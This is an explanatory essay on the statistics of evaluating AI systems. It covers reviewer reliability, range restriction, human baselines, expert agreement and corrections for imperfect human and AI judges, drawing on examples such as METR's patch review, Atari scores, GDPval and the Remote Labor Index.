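*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several studies with low reliability had used restricted ranges, and describes a reanalysis of two datasets with full ranges. The first was a random sample of 2,076 successful and unsuccessful NIH applications from 2014 to 2016. Reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. In the second, 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. The NSF experiment gave similar results,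 with correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 between averages of three or four reviewers, which imply a reliability of about 0.3 for one reviewer.

The researchers then recalculated reliability using only the NIH applications with the best average scores. Once they had dropped about the worst third, their estimate was zero. When they dropped the best applications instead, they had to remove more than half before the estimate fell to zero, which suggests that reviewers tell weak applications apart more easily than strong ones.

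This demonstration probably exaggerates the effect of range restriction on Pier's result. The researchers selected applications by the same scores whose reliability they were measuring, which removes apparent differences as well as real ones, whereas Pier's applications had been through an earlier, separate review. Common estimation methods also tend to return exactly zero when each application has only two or three reviews, even if the true reliability is somewhat higher. These methods subtract the variation expected from reviewer error, and by chance that can leave nothing.

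A rough calculation shows how far selection alone should lower reliability. Suppose three NIH reviewers pick the top 18% of applications, about the share that Pier's sample represents, and new reviewers score only those. If quality and errors follow bell curves, the reliability of one new reviewer should fall from 0.34 to about 0.21. If the first review picked the best applications without error, it should fall to about 0.10. Pier's interval of 0 to 0.14 includes the second value but not the first. Range restriction can therefore explain much of the result, and perhaps all of it if the full NIH process is much more accurate than the scores of three reviewers.

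Forscher and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a narrow range of quality fully explains the low agreement between reviewers. In their experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications, half of which had won funding at the first attempt. For the other half, the scientists read the rejected version, which won funding only after revision. The applications therefore varied more in quality than a sample of immediate successes would. Each had about 26 reviewers, so a shortage of reviews cannot have produced a false estimate of zero agreement. Yet the combined reliability of three reviewers was only about 0.2, which implies less than 0.1 for one.

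The experiment still excluded applications that never won funding, which are probably the easiest to identify as weak. It replaced applicants' names with invented ones to protect their identity, so reviewers could not rely on shared knowledge of who was respected in the field. Reviewers also did not discuss the applications, and Forscher and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might make the final scores more reliable, although Carnes and Pier's results are not encouraging.

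The right range of applications to study depends on the question. The 0.61 for all NIH applications shows that reviewers' scores contain information, so the process is not a lottery. But a funder that can pay for only the top fifth must choose among strong applications, where the same reviewers are much less reliable. They may have put less effort into fine distinctions at the top because the NIH asks them to score on a scale that covers every kind of application. They might do better if asked to compare only the finalists.

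Golden patches are a restricted range too, since projects merged all of them. A reliability coefficient calculated only from them could be close to zero even if maintainers were good at telling useful patches from useless ones. The re-approval rate could still be high. If every golden patch had the same 95% chance of approval, the re-approval rate would be 95%, but the reliability would be zero because the patches wouldn't differ in their chance of approval.

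### Norwegian funders

Hesselberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using ordinary applications, including unsuccessful ones. Their September 2026 analysis started with 134,991 reviews, of which 89,284 were complete enough for the main results. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging all of an application's reviews, usually three to five, raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65.

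Even here, range restriction affected the comparison between funders. The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability for a single review, 0.18, although its reviewers' scores were closer together than those at any other funder. The Norwegian Cancer Society had the highest, 0.29. The published figures imply that the variance due to reviewer disagreement was about 0.58 at Dam and 0.87 at the Cancer Society, while the variance between applications was 0.13 at Dam and 0.36 at the Cancer Society. If Dam's applications had differed as much as the Cancer Society's, its reliability would have been about 0.38, higher than the Cancer Society's.

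Reliability can also be converted into an approximate re-approval rate. The reliability of an average score is the correlation one would expect between two independent groups of reviewers of the same size. If scores follow a bell curve and both groups approve the same share of applications, the rates are:

| Reliability of the average score | Top 20% approved | Top 50% approved | Top 80% approved |
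|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (a lottery) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 44% | 67% | 86% |
| 0.65 | 53% | 73% | 88% |

With a fifth of applications approved, the Norwegian figures imply re-approval rates close to the roughly 50% at NeurIPS. Hesselberg and colleagues say that the most direct test would be to send the same applications to independent panels, but that this is usually too expensive and difficult.

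They also looked for the sources of disagreement, and here it is easy to misread their results. They report that stable differences between reviewers account for 3.1% of the variance. This is not 3.1% of the variance in scores. For each review, they calculated how far the score was from the application's average, ignoring whether it was higher or lower, and then divided up the variance in these distances:

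| Source | Share of the variance in disagreement |
|---|---:|
| Differences between applications | 24.1% |
| Differences between funders | 17.0% |
| Differences between reviewers | 3.1% |
| Differences between funding programmes | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 55.2% |

The 24.1% therefore means that some applications provoke more disagreement than others, not that quality explains a quarter of the scores. The 17.0% comes almost entirely from the Kavli Trust, which had only 12 reviewers. Without that funder, the share falls to 0.5%.

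The 3.1% is also weaker evidence against stable reviewer habits than it looks. If two reviewers both scored every application, one always a point above their average and the other always a point below, all their disagreement would come from a lasting difference in strictness. But both would always be exactly one point from the average, so the analysis would show no difference between them, and the reviewers' share would be 0%.

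The 1.5% figure given earlier for the effect of correcting every reviewer's general leniency or strictness is better evidence. It suggests that training all reviewers to use the same average score would not help much. It is still unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from passing mood, partly because, according to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, most research on the reliability of grant review has compared different reviewers rather than the same reviewers at different times.

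## Three different quantities called a ceiling

A ceiling is the highest score that faultless work could get from a given judge or test. If a teacher never gives more than 18 marks out of 20, the ceiling is 18, and a mark of 9 is half of what was possible. An AI system can exceed the re-approval rate, the human baseline and the agreement between experts, so none of these is a ceiling, although evaluators sometimes divide the system's score by one of them as if it were.

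| | What it measures | When an AI system can exceed it | What 100% after division means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-approval rate | How often reviewers approve work that earlier reviewers accepted | When its work is better than the average accepted work | Reviewers approve the AI work as often as the accepted work |
| Human baseline | How well certain people did under certain conditions | Whenever it does better than those people | The AI system does as well as those people, however well or badly that was |
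| Expert agreement | How closely two experts' judgments match | When it judges work more accurately than a single expert | The AI judge matches an expert as closely as another expert does |

### The re-approval rate

METR divides raw scores by 68%, which treats 68% as a ceiling. This is correct if every acceptable patch has the same 68% chance of approval, however good it is. An AI system that wrote only acceptable patches would then have a raw score of about 68% and a normalized score of 100%, and could do better only by luck.

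But the 68% is an average, and some golden patches probably had a much better chance of approval than others. Suppose half of them are clean, with a 90% chance, and half are awkward, with a 46% chance. The average is still 68%. An AI system that writes only clean patches has a raw score of 90% and a normalized score of 132%. It scores above 100% because its patches are better than the average merged patch, not because the reviewers made any special allowance for it. The normalized score therefore makes sense as a comparison with merged human work, but not as the share of the system's work that is acceptable.

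The same reviewers could give a normalized score of almost 100% to a system that often fails. If the system writes clean patches for three quarters of the tasks and useless ones for the rest, reviewers approve about 68% of its work, which matches their approval rate for the golden patches.

Golden patches are also a harder comparison than a person's first attempt, because they are finished and selected work. Suppose the maintainers would approve only 40% of people's first attempts. An AI system with a raw score of 34% would then do half as well as the golden patches but 85% as well as people on their first attempt. A reader who sees a score of "50% of the golden baseline" could easily think the system did half as well as people on their first attempt.

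The automated tests make the comparison even harder. The models' patches passed them on only about 58% of tasks, so the average normalized score would have been 85% even if the maintainers had approved every passing patch.

### Human baselines in Atari games

Human baselines became popular in AI research through video games. In 2015 an AI system called DQN reached what its creators considered human-level play in many games for the Atari 2600 console. Researchers needed a way to combine results from games with very different points systems, and they settled on the human-normalized score:

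human-normalized score = (AI score − random score) / (human score − random score).

A human-normalized score is 0% for a program that presses buttons at random and 100% for the human player. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives the reference values. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human earned 30.5, so an AI system with 405 points scores 1,400%.

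The subtraction matters in games where random play earns a lot. In Crazy Climber, random play earns about 10,800 points, compared with about 35,800 for the human. Without the subtraction, random button presses would count as 30% of human performance. METR's formula has no such subtraction, which amounts to assuming that maintainers never approve a worthless patch.

The main criticism, made by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, is that the player behind these values was far from the best, so a score above 100% doesn't justify the word "superhuman". They applied the same formula to the human world records for 58 games and got a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading AI system, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%, well above 100% but far below the human records.

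The large gap between the mean and the median shows another weakness. When the human score is barely above the random score, the formula divides by a small number, so a few games can dominate the average. A system that scores 1,400% in Breakout and 0% in Private Eye averages 700% over the two games, although it has learned nothing useful about Private Eye.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) repeated the objection after Agent57's creators called the system superhuman for beating the baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) replaces the human score in the formula with the world record, so 100% means matching the best result any person has achieved. Even the record isn't a ceiling, since someone may break it.

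The 2026 paper on Pong still takes its human scores from the original research and calls the player a professional, while Toromanoff and colleagues label the same baseline a beginner. Readers who see only "150% of human performance" cannot tell how skilled the human was.

### A baseline far below the ceiling

Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, shows how low a human baseline can be even when the humans are qualified. Its benchmark uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, the doctor or AI system starts without most of the facts and has to ask questions, order tests and decide when to give a final diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals the information requested.

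Microsoft's AI system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians found it in 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22% without it. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the AI system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Dividing 83% by 36% gives a normalized score of 231%, which hides the AI system's misses. If the expected diagnoses are right, the ceiling here is 100%, and the system missed about 52 of the 304 cases. Normalizing would also make a poor system look good, because a system with a normalized score of 100% would be wrong in 64% of cases.

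The baseline also depends heavily on the test conditions. The AI system scored 83%, which was 3.8 times the accuracy of the physicians who had no references and 2.3 times the accuracy of those who did. The first figure is close to the fourfold advantage that the early version reported. EconoTimes also points out that Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists. Hospitals often bring in specialists for unusual cases, and a team of them might have set a much higher baseline.

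The comparison with physicians is still good evidence that the AI system beats a generalist working alone on these simulated cases. But 83% is easier to interpret than 231%, and readers can compare it with whichever human figure is relevant.

### Parity in direct comparisons

Some evaluators avoid division by asking an expert whether the AI's work or a human's is better. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark does this for office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI system and the human. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

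If the two pieces of work are equally good overall and the grader must choose a winner, each side should win half the time, so parity is 50%. Parity is also 50% if ties are allowed and each counts as half a win. A perfect AI system could get 100%.

Many evaluators instead report how often the AI work is *at least as good*, which gives the AI system full credit for ties. If graders declare a tie in a share *t* of comparisons, two equally good workers each win (1 − *t*)/2 of them, so

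parity = (1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2.

Parity is a win-or-tie rate of 55% when 10% of comparisons are ties, and 70% when 40% are. GDPval's best system in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. That is 2.4 points below 50%, so its distance from parity was 2.4 points plus half the rate of ties.

Nobody knows what score on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) would mean parity with human freelancers. The benchmark contains 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and small games, each with the work a freelancer produced for it. For each project, three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

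A second, equally skilled freelancer would gain from ties under this rule and might score well over 50%. But the human work in the index is selected, much like golden patches. Freelancers supplied work from past jobs, and the researchers narrowed 550 initial projects to the final set over several rounds of review, which included checking the finished work. A second freelancer trying an unfamiliar brief for the first time would sometimes misread what the client wanted, and could score well below 50%.

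This didn't matter much when the benchmark appeared, because the best AI system had an automation rate of 2.5%. It matters now because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That might be far below the rate a second freelancer would get or already above it, and the only way to find out is to pay some freelancers to redo the projects.

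### How GDPval handles disagreement

Two GDPval graders who compare the same pair of files often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues give a grader's verdict a value of 1 if the AI work is better, 0 if the human work is better, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the absolute difference between their values, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%.

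The researchers did not divide the win rates by this figure, and they report the agreement separately. They sampled each AI system three times on each task and had three experts grade each sample. This gave nine comparisons per system on each task, and the extra graders make the average steadier.

Leaving out the division was sensible, because random errors in approving excellent work can only lower its score, while random errors in choosing between two pieces of work pull the win rate towards 50%. Suppose an AI system's work is better on 80% of tasks, and graders pick the better work 80% of the time. The system wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of comparisons. If its work is better on only 20% of tasks, it wins 32%. If its work is better on half the tasks, the errors make no difference. Dividing every win rate by 0.708 would raise them all, including those that grading errors have already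 made too high.

Biased errors don't cancel this way. The graders could sometimes guess which AI system had produced a file, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader who disliked AI work could then mark it down consistently, and nine comparisons would reveal that bias no better than one.

### When the AI system is the judge

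An AI grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, even though agreement between experts looks most like a ceiling when the AI system does the judging. If experts agree with one another only 71% of the time, that figure reflects the errors of both experts in each comparison, whereas a perfect judge's agreement with one expert would be reduced only by that expert's errors.

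The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904. Suppose each expert's score for a piece of work is the sum of two parts:

expert's score = shared view of the quality + the expert's own error.

The errors have the same variance for every expert, and they are unrelated to the quality and to one another. Two experts' scores then move together only because of the shared part, so the correlation between them is

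*r* = variance of shared view / variance of one expert's scores.

A perfect judge reports the shared view with no error. The covariance between the judge and an expert is again just the variance of the shared view. To turn it into a correlation, we divide by the standard deviations of both sets of scores:

correlation of perfect judge with expert = variance of shared view / (SD of shared view × SD of expert's scores) = SD of shared view / SD of expert's scores = √*r*.

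Spearman's correction for attenuation is the general version. It estimates what a correlation would be without random error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A perfect judge has a reliability of 1, so the divisor is the square root of the expert's reliability.

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the average scores of the two committees had a correlation of 0.586. The square root is about 0.77, so a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of 0.77 with one committee's average. This is how different AI paper reviewers would look:

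| AI reviewer's correlation with one committee | Divided by 0.586 | Estimated correlation with the shared view |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | 68% | 0.52 |
| 0.586 | 100% | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 119% | 0.91 |
| 0.77 | 131% | 1.00 |

An AI reviewer that scores 100% after division is as accurate as one committee. It can still improve considerably, because the real limit is 131%.

The limit depends on how many people's scores go into the average. Huang estimates that shared quality accounts for 26% to 32% of the variation between single reviews in 2021, which implies that a perfect judge would have a correlation of only 0.51 to 0.57 with a single reviewer. An AI system compared with single reviewers will therefore look worse than one compared with committees, even if the two are equally good.

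### The GDPval grader

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an AI grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons as the experts. It agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, which they describe as only 5% below the 70.8% agreement between experts. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that the grader is 93% as good as a human.

Both figures include a lot of agreement by chance. If graders always chose a winner and each side won half the time, two graders choosing at random would agree on 50% of comparisons. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between two graders would be twice their agreement minus 1, or 0.416 for the experts and 0.314 for an expert and the AI grader.

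By Spearman's result, a perfect judge would then have a correlation of √0.416, or 0.645, with an expert, which is equivalent to agreeing 82% of the time. The AI grader was therefore about 16 points below the limit instead of 5. By the same reasoning, the grader would pick the side that experts collectively favour about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a single expert. Chance alone would give 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of a single expert's.

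These numbers are approximate, because real graders sometimes declare ties and AI systems do not win exactly half the time. The calculation also assumes that all comparisons are equally difficult, and the limit will be different if some are obvious and others nearly impossible to judge. GPT-5 is an old model by now, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would grade.

The assumption of unrelated errors is probably wrong too. The AI grader agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that AI models often favour their own answers. Such a preference distorts comparisons between companies, and it can't be seen in a single agreement figure for all models.

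Errors that the AI system shares with an expert raise its correlation with that expert. An AI reviewer that has read an expert's report may repeat that expert's peculiar opinions, and the correlation could then exceed √*r* even though the AI's judgment is poor. The perfect judge is perfect only at finding the view that experts share, including any shared bias.

### Agreement about the AI system's own work

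When experts judge an AI system's work, the ceiling on its score can't be inferred from how often they agree. Two reviewers who reject everything agree 100% of the time, but the highest score a system can get from them is zero.

Agreement can also be high because nearly all the work is bad. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether AI work was good enough. But two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would have agreed on about 95%. The real evaluators must have been doing better than choosing at random, because three random votes at that rate would have produced a majority for acceptance on only about 0.2% of projects. Still, they agreed so often mostly because it was easy to reject corrupted files, eight-second videos in place of eight-minute ones, and childlike drawings.

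Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest longer evaluations by more experienced evaluators. At an automation rate of 41%, two evaluators accepting projects at random would agree only 52% of the time, so the 94.4% agreement may no longer hold.

### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy, or its highest possible score too low, to separate strong performers. For example, two pupils can both get full marks in a spelling test even if one spells much better than the other.

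Medical AI reached this point with multiple-choice exams. In The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King of Microsoft AI says that AI has become very good at getting a "100% pass rate" on them, but that no patient ever arrived with a neat summary. Once the AI systems had to gather the facts themselves, differences between them appeared again. In the early version of Microsoft's study, the software that coordinates the diagnosis raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points, an improvement that could not have shown up on an exam where every model already scored 100%.

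Ceilings can differ widely within one benchmark, as they do in the Atari games. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the best possible result is 21–0, or 118% on the human-normalized scale. In Boxing a perfect result is 100–0, or 833%. Two excellent players who differ in skill will therefore have almost the same score in Pong but may be hundreds of percentage points apart in Boxing.

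Faulty tests can lower a ceiling without anyone noticing. If the tests rejected every correct solution to the 82 seriously faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 84%. The best score in early 2026, 80.9%, would then be close to the limit, and a score of 95% would be better evidence of memorized answers than of skill.

Expert approval has ceiling effects for two reasons. A yes-or-no decision treats a patch that barely passes the same as an excellent one, and mistaken rejections lower the highest score a system can expect. Suppose reviewers approve any acceptable patch 68% of the time. On average, a system whose patches are all acceptable will score 68%, and one with 95% acceptable patches will score 64.6%. With 95 tasks, chance alone typically moves each score by about five points, so the study would often rank the two systems in the wrong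 order. Dividing both scores by 0.68 restores the five-point gap but enlarges the random error by the same factor, so the ranking is no more reliable.

Comparing AI systems directly with each other can reveal differences that a pass mark hides. The Remote Labor Index had the reverse problem in 2025, a floor effect, because almost all the AI work failed. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an automation rate of 2.1%. So Mazeika and colleagues also showed evaluators the work of two AI systems at a time and asked which was closer to what the client needed. They converted the answers into Elo scores, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of being preferred. They fixed the human freelancers' score at 1,000.

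| AI system | Automation rate | Elo score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 |

Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less than two percentage points apart in automation rate, but the 98-point gap in their Elo scores means evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. ChatGPT agent completed fewer projects than GPT-5 but had a higher Elo score, so its failures may have been closer to usable work.

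The same method works at the top of the scale. Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit, because evaluators can replace the human work with the work of ever stronger AI models. Once most systems beat the human almost every time, a comparison with last year's best model will separate them again. But a score of 50% will then mean parity with that model, so evaluators who also want to compare the systems with people will have to keep some human work in the test.

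## What dividing by the re-approval rate assumes

In METR's example, reviewers approve 34% of an AI system's patches and 68% of the golden patches, and 34% divided by 68% is 50%. The natural reading is that half of the system's patches are acceptable. This follows if four statements are true:

- Every golden patch is acceptable.
- Reviewers never approve an unacceptable patch.
- Reviewers make the same mistakes on AI patches as on human ones.
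- A patch's chance of approval depends only on whether it is acceptable, not on how good or bad it is.

If every golden patch is acceptable, each rejection of one is a mistake, and reviewers approve 68% of acceptable patches. If they make the same mistakes on AI work, they will also approve 68% of the system's acceptable patches, even if those are better or worse than the golden ones. If they approve none of the system's other patches, 34 approvals out of 100 mean that 50 patches were acceptable, since 68% of 50 is 34.

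All four statements are doubtful. Some of the ways they can fail make the 50% too high, and others make it too low.

### The general formula

As before, if *p* is the share of the AI system's work that is acceptable,

raw score = true approval rate × *p* + false approval rate × (1 − *p*).

Collecting the terms with *p* gives

raw score = false approval rate + *p* × (true approval rate − false approval rate),

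and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (raw score − false approval rate) / (true approval rate − false approval rate).

A batch's raw score would equal the false approval rate if none of its work were acceptable, and the true approval rate if all of it were. The formula gives the raw score's distance from the false approval rate as a fraction of the distance between the two rates. When reviewers never approve unacceptable work, the false approval rate is zero, and the formula reduces to dividing the raw score by the true approval rate.

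The formula comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that when a test makes mistakes, the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gives a correction. The correction fails if healthy people test positive as often as sick people, because the denominator is then zero and the results contain no information about the disease.

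In METR's example, the answer depends heavily on the false approval rate:

| False approval rate | Calculation | Acceptable share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 34 / 68 | 50% |
| 5% | 29 / 63 | 46% |
| 10% | 24 / 58 | 41% |
| 15% | 19 / 53 | 36% |
| 20% | 14 / 48 | 29% |

At a false approval rate of about 16.5%, the wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections cancel out, and the raw score of 34% is correct. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example with similar error rates. A test detects 70% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 25% of people have the disease, 25% also test positive, but three in ten positive results are wrong. If 10% have it, 16% test positive.

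### Corrections for AI judges

Researchers now apply the same formula to AI judges, language models that grade the work of other models. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have people label a sample of answers as correct or incorrect, and measure how often the AI judge approves each kind. They then use these rates to correct the judge's score for a much larger set of answers.

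Their main example is a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time gets a raw score of 60% from this judge. Dividing by 90% would raise the score to 67%, further from the truth, while the full formula gives 50%. The raw score is too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for models above that.

Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, but the confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven AI judges they examined there was accurate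 enough to make the corrected score more precise than the human labels alone.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies an AI judge that looks for failures by AI agents handling transactions and finds only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If the judge never raised a false alarm, one could estimate the true failure rate by dividing the rate it reports by 0.2. The paper calls this the optimistic limit. It also warns that the result is only a rough illustration, because the 0.2 refers to patterns of failure while the reported rate refers to single turns of a conversation. If the judge reports no failures, dividing by any detection rate still gives zero.

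*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the Rogan–Gladen formula requires a judge that does better than random guessing. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the formula with methods that give more precise estimates from the same human labels. But Lee and colleagues show that some alternatives, unlike the formula, give wrong estimates when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the test set.

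### Approving bad work

Nobody has measured how often METR's maintainers approved unacceptable patches, but their decisions set an upper limit. They accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. That figure is a weighted average of their approval rates for acceptable and unacceptable patches. If they approved acceptable patches more readily, they can't have approved more than about 40% of the unacceptable ones.

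AI reviewers approve a lot of bad code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written patches for Django. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but Shen and colleagues classed 55 as wrong, mostly because the patches failed a stronger set of tests. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. Depending on the model and its effort setting, they accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

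Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort approved 94% of the correct patches and 47% of the wrong ones. About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong according to the stronger tests. In a batch like that, 83% of patches are correct and this reviewer would approve 86%. Dividing 86% by 94% would give 92%, which is further from the correct 83% than the raw score is.

The real false approval rates may be lower. An AI system checked the 55 wrong patches and judged that, for 32 of them, the problem report didn't require the behaviour the failing test checked, so some of the "wrongful" approvals may have been right. Human maintainers may also wrongly approve fewer patches because they know their own projects well, although METR's maintainers had to work without automated checks.

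A high re-approval rate would not rule out wrongful approvals. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort and never changed its verdict, yet at that setting it accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Dividing by Opus's re-approval rate would therefore leave the score unchanged.

In METR's study, the tests limited the effect of false approvals, because the researchers counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. Applying the general formula only to the patches that passed lowers the models' average normalized score from 33% to 29% if the false approval rate is 10%, and to 27% if it is 15%. But bad patches that pass the tests are also the hardest for reviewers to spot, so the false approval rate for them could well be higher.

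Wrongful approvals inflate the scores of weak AI systems most. Suppose a system has a raw score of 12% and reviewers approve 10% of unacceptable work. Plain division gives 18%, but the formula gives about 3%, because about four fifths of the approvals are mistakes.

The same thing happens in drug trials. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which a questionnaire classed 48% of the treated men and 14% of the placebo group as having normal function. The questionnaire correctly identifies 97% of men with normal function but wrongly classes 12% of the others as normal. Mistakes alone could therefore account for most of the placebo group's 14%. After correction, the rates were 43% and 2%, and the ratio between the groups rose from 3.5 to almost 19. Dividing both rates by 97% would have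 left the ratio at 3.5.

Even rare false positives can distort results when few people have the condition. In simulations for *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a false positive rate of 1% made the odds ratio used to measure vaccine effect between 8% and 38% too high.

### Golden patches that were not acceptable

Suppose only 85% of the golden patches are acceptable and reviewers reject all the others. The 68 approvals per 100 golden patches then come from 85 acceptable ones, so reviewers approve 68/85, or 80%, of the acceptable patches. If they approve the AI system's acceptable work at the same rate, the acceptable share of its work is 34% divided by 80%, or 42.5%.

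But 42.5% is exactly half of 85%, so the 50% is still correct as a comparison with the golden patches. If *g* is the share of golden patches that are acceptable, and reviewers approve no unacceptable work, the true approval rate cancels out:

raw score / re-approval rate = (true approval rate × *p*) / (true approval rate × *g*) = *p* / *g*.

The AI system's patches are acceptable half as often as merged human patches (the golden patches). If every golden patch is acceptable, half of the system's patches are acceptable. Otherwise, fewer than half are.

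Epidemiologists rely on the same cancellation. Goldstein and colleagues note that a ratio between two groups is close to correct when the test gives almost no false positives, however many true cases it misses. Cappelleri and Chambers illustrate this with an imaginary trial in which 80% of one group and 40% of the other truly respond to treatment. A questionnaire that misses half the responders in both groups still gives the correct ratio of 2. One that finds every responder but has a 5% false positive rate gives 1.88.

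With false approvals, the comparison becomes

*p* / *g* = (raw score − false approval rate) / (re-approval rate − false approval rate).

If the false approval rate is 10%, the AI system's patches are acceptable 41% as often as the merged human patches, whatever share of the human patches is acceptable. If that share is 85%, about 35% of the system's patches are acceptable.

Whether a golden patch is acceptable can depend on what the reviewer is asked. OpenAI points out that problem reports and pull requests come from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the merged code does not always match the problem description. A reviewer may therefore be right to reject a patch as an answer to the task as written, even though the project was right to merge it.

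### Different mistakes on AI and human work

A golden patch that fixes two additional bugs may confuse a reviewer who has read about only one. An AI system given the same description would rarely write such a patch. Suppose reviewers reject 20 of every 100 golden patches for reasons like this, which don't apply to AI work. They approve 68 of the other 80, or 85%. If they also approve 85% of the AI system's acceptable patches, the acceptable share is 34/85, or 40%.

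Other differences would make division too harsh on the AI system. Each row below changes one thing and assumes that reviewers approve no unacceptable work:

| Situation | Approval rate for acceptable AI work | Acceptable share |
|---|---:|---:|
| A fifth of golden patches fail for reasons that AI work does not share | 85% | 40% |
| Reviewers make the same mistakes on both | 68% | 50% |
| The automated tests wrongly fail a tenth of acceptable AI patches | 61% | 56% |
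| Reviewers recognise some golden patches, and would otherwise approve only 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Reviewers dislike the style of AI code | 55% | 62% |

The faulty tests are the best documented of these problems. Every golden patch passes the benchmark's tests, so a test that requires one particular function name can only lower the AI system's score. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 tasks, about a sixth of the benchmark. If the tests for those tasks rejected every correct AI patch, and the system solved those tasks as often as the others, reviewers and tests together would accept only 57% of its acceptable work. The acceptable share would then be about 60%. METR's small check suggests a smaller correction.

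A correction can fail badly when its error rates come from someone else's work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one AI judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

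The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its approval rate was only about 9 points higher for Gemma's correct answers than for the incorrect ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen. The formula divides by this difference, known as Youden's index, so a small difference greatly magnifies errors in the raw score. At 9 points, a one-point error shifts the result by 11 points. In METR's example, with a false approval rate of 10%, the difference is 58 points, and the same error shifts the result by less than two points.

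When the correction used separate error rates for each model, it put the two almost level, but its 95% interval for Gemma ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from human labels for each model's own answers and uses the AI judge only to refine the estimate. It put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of five.

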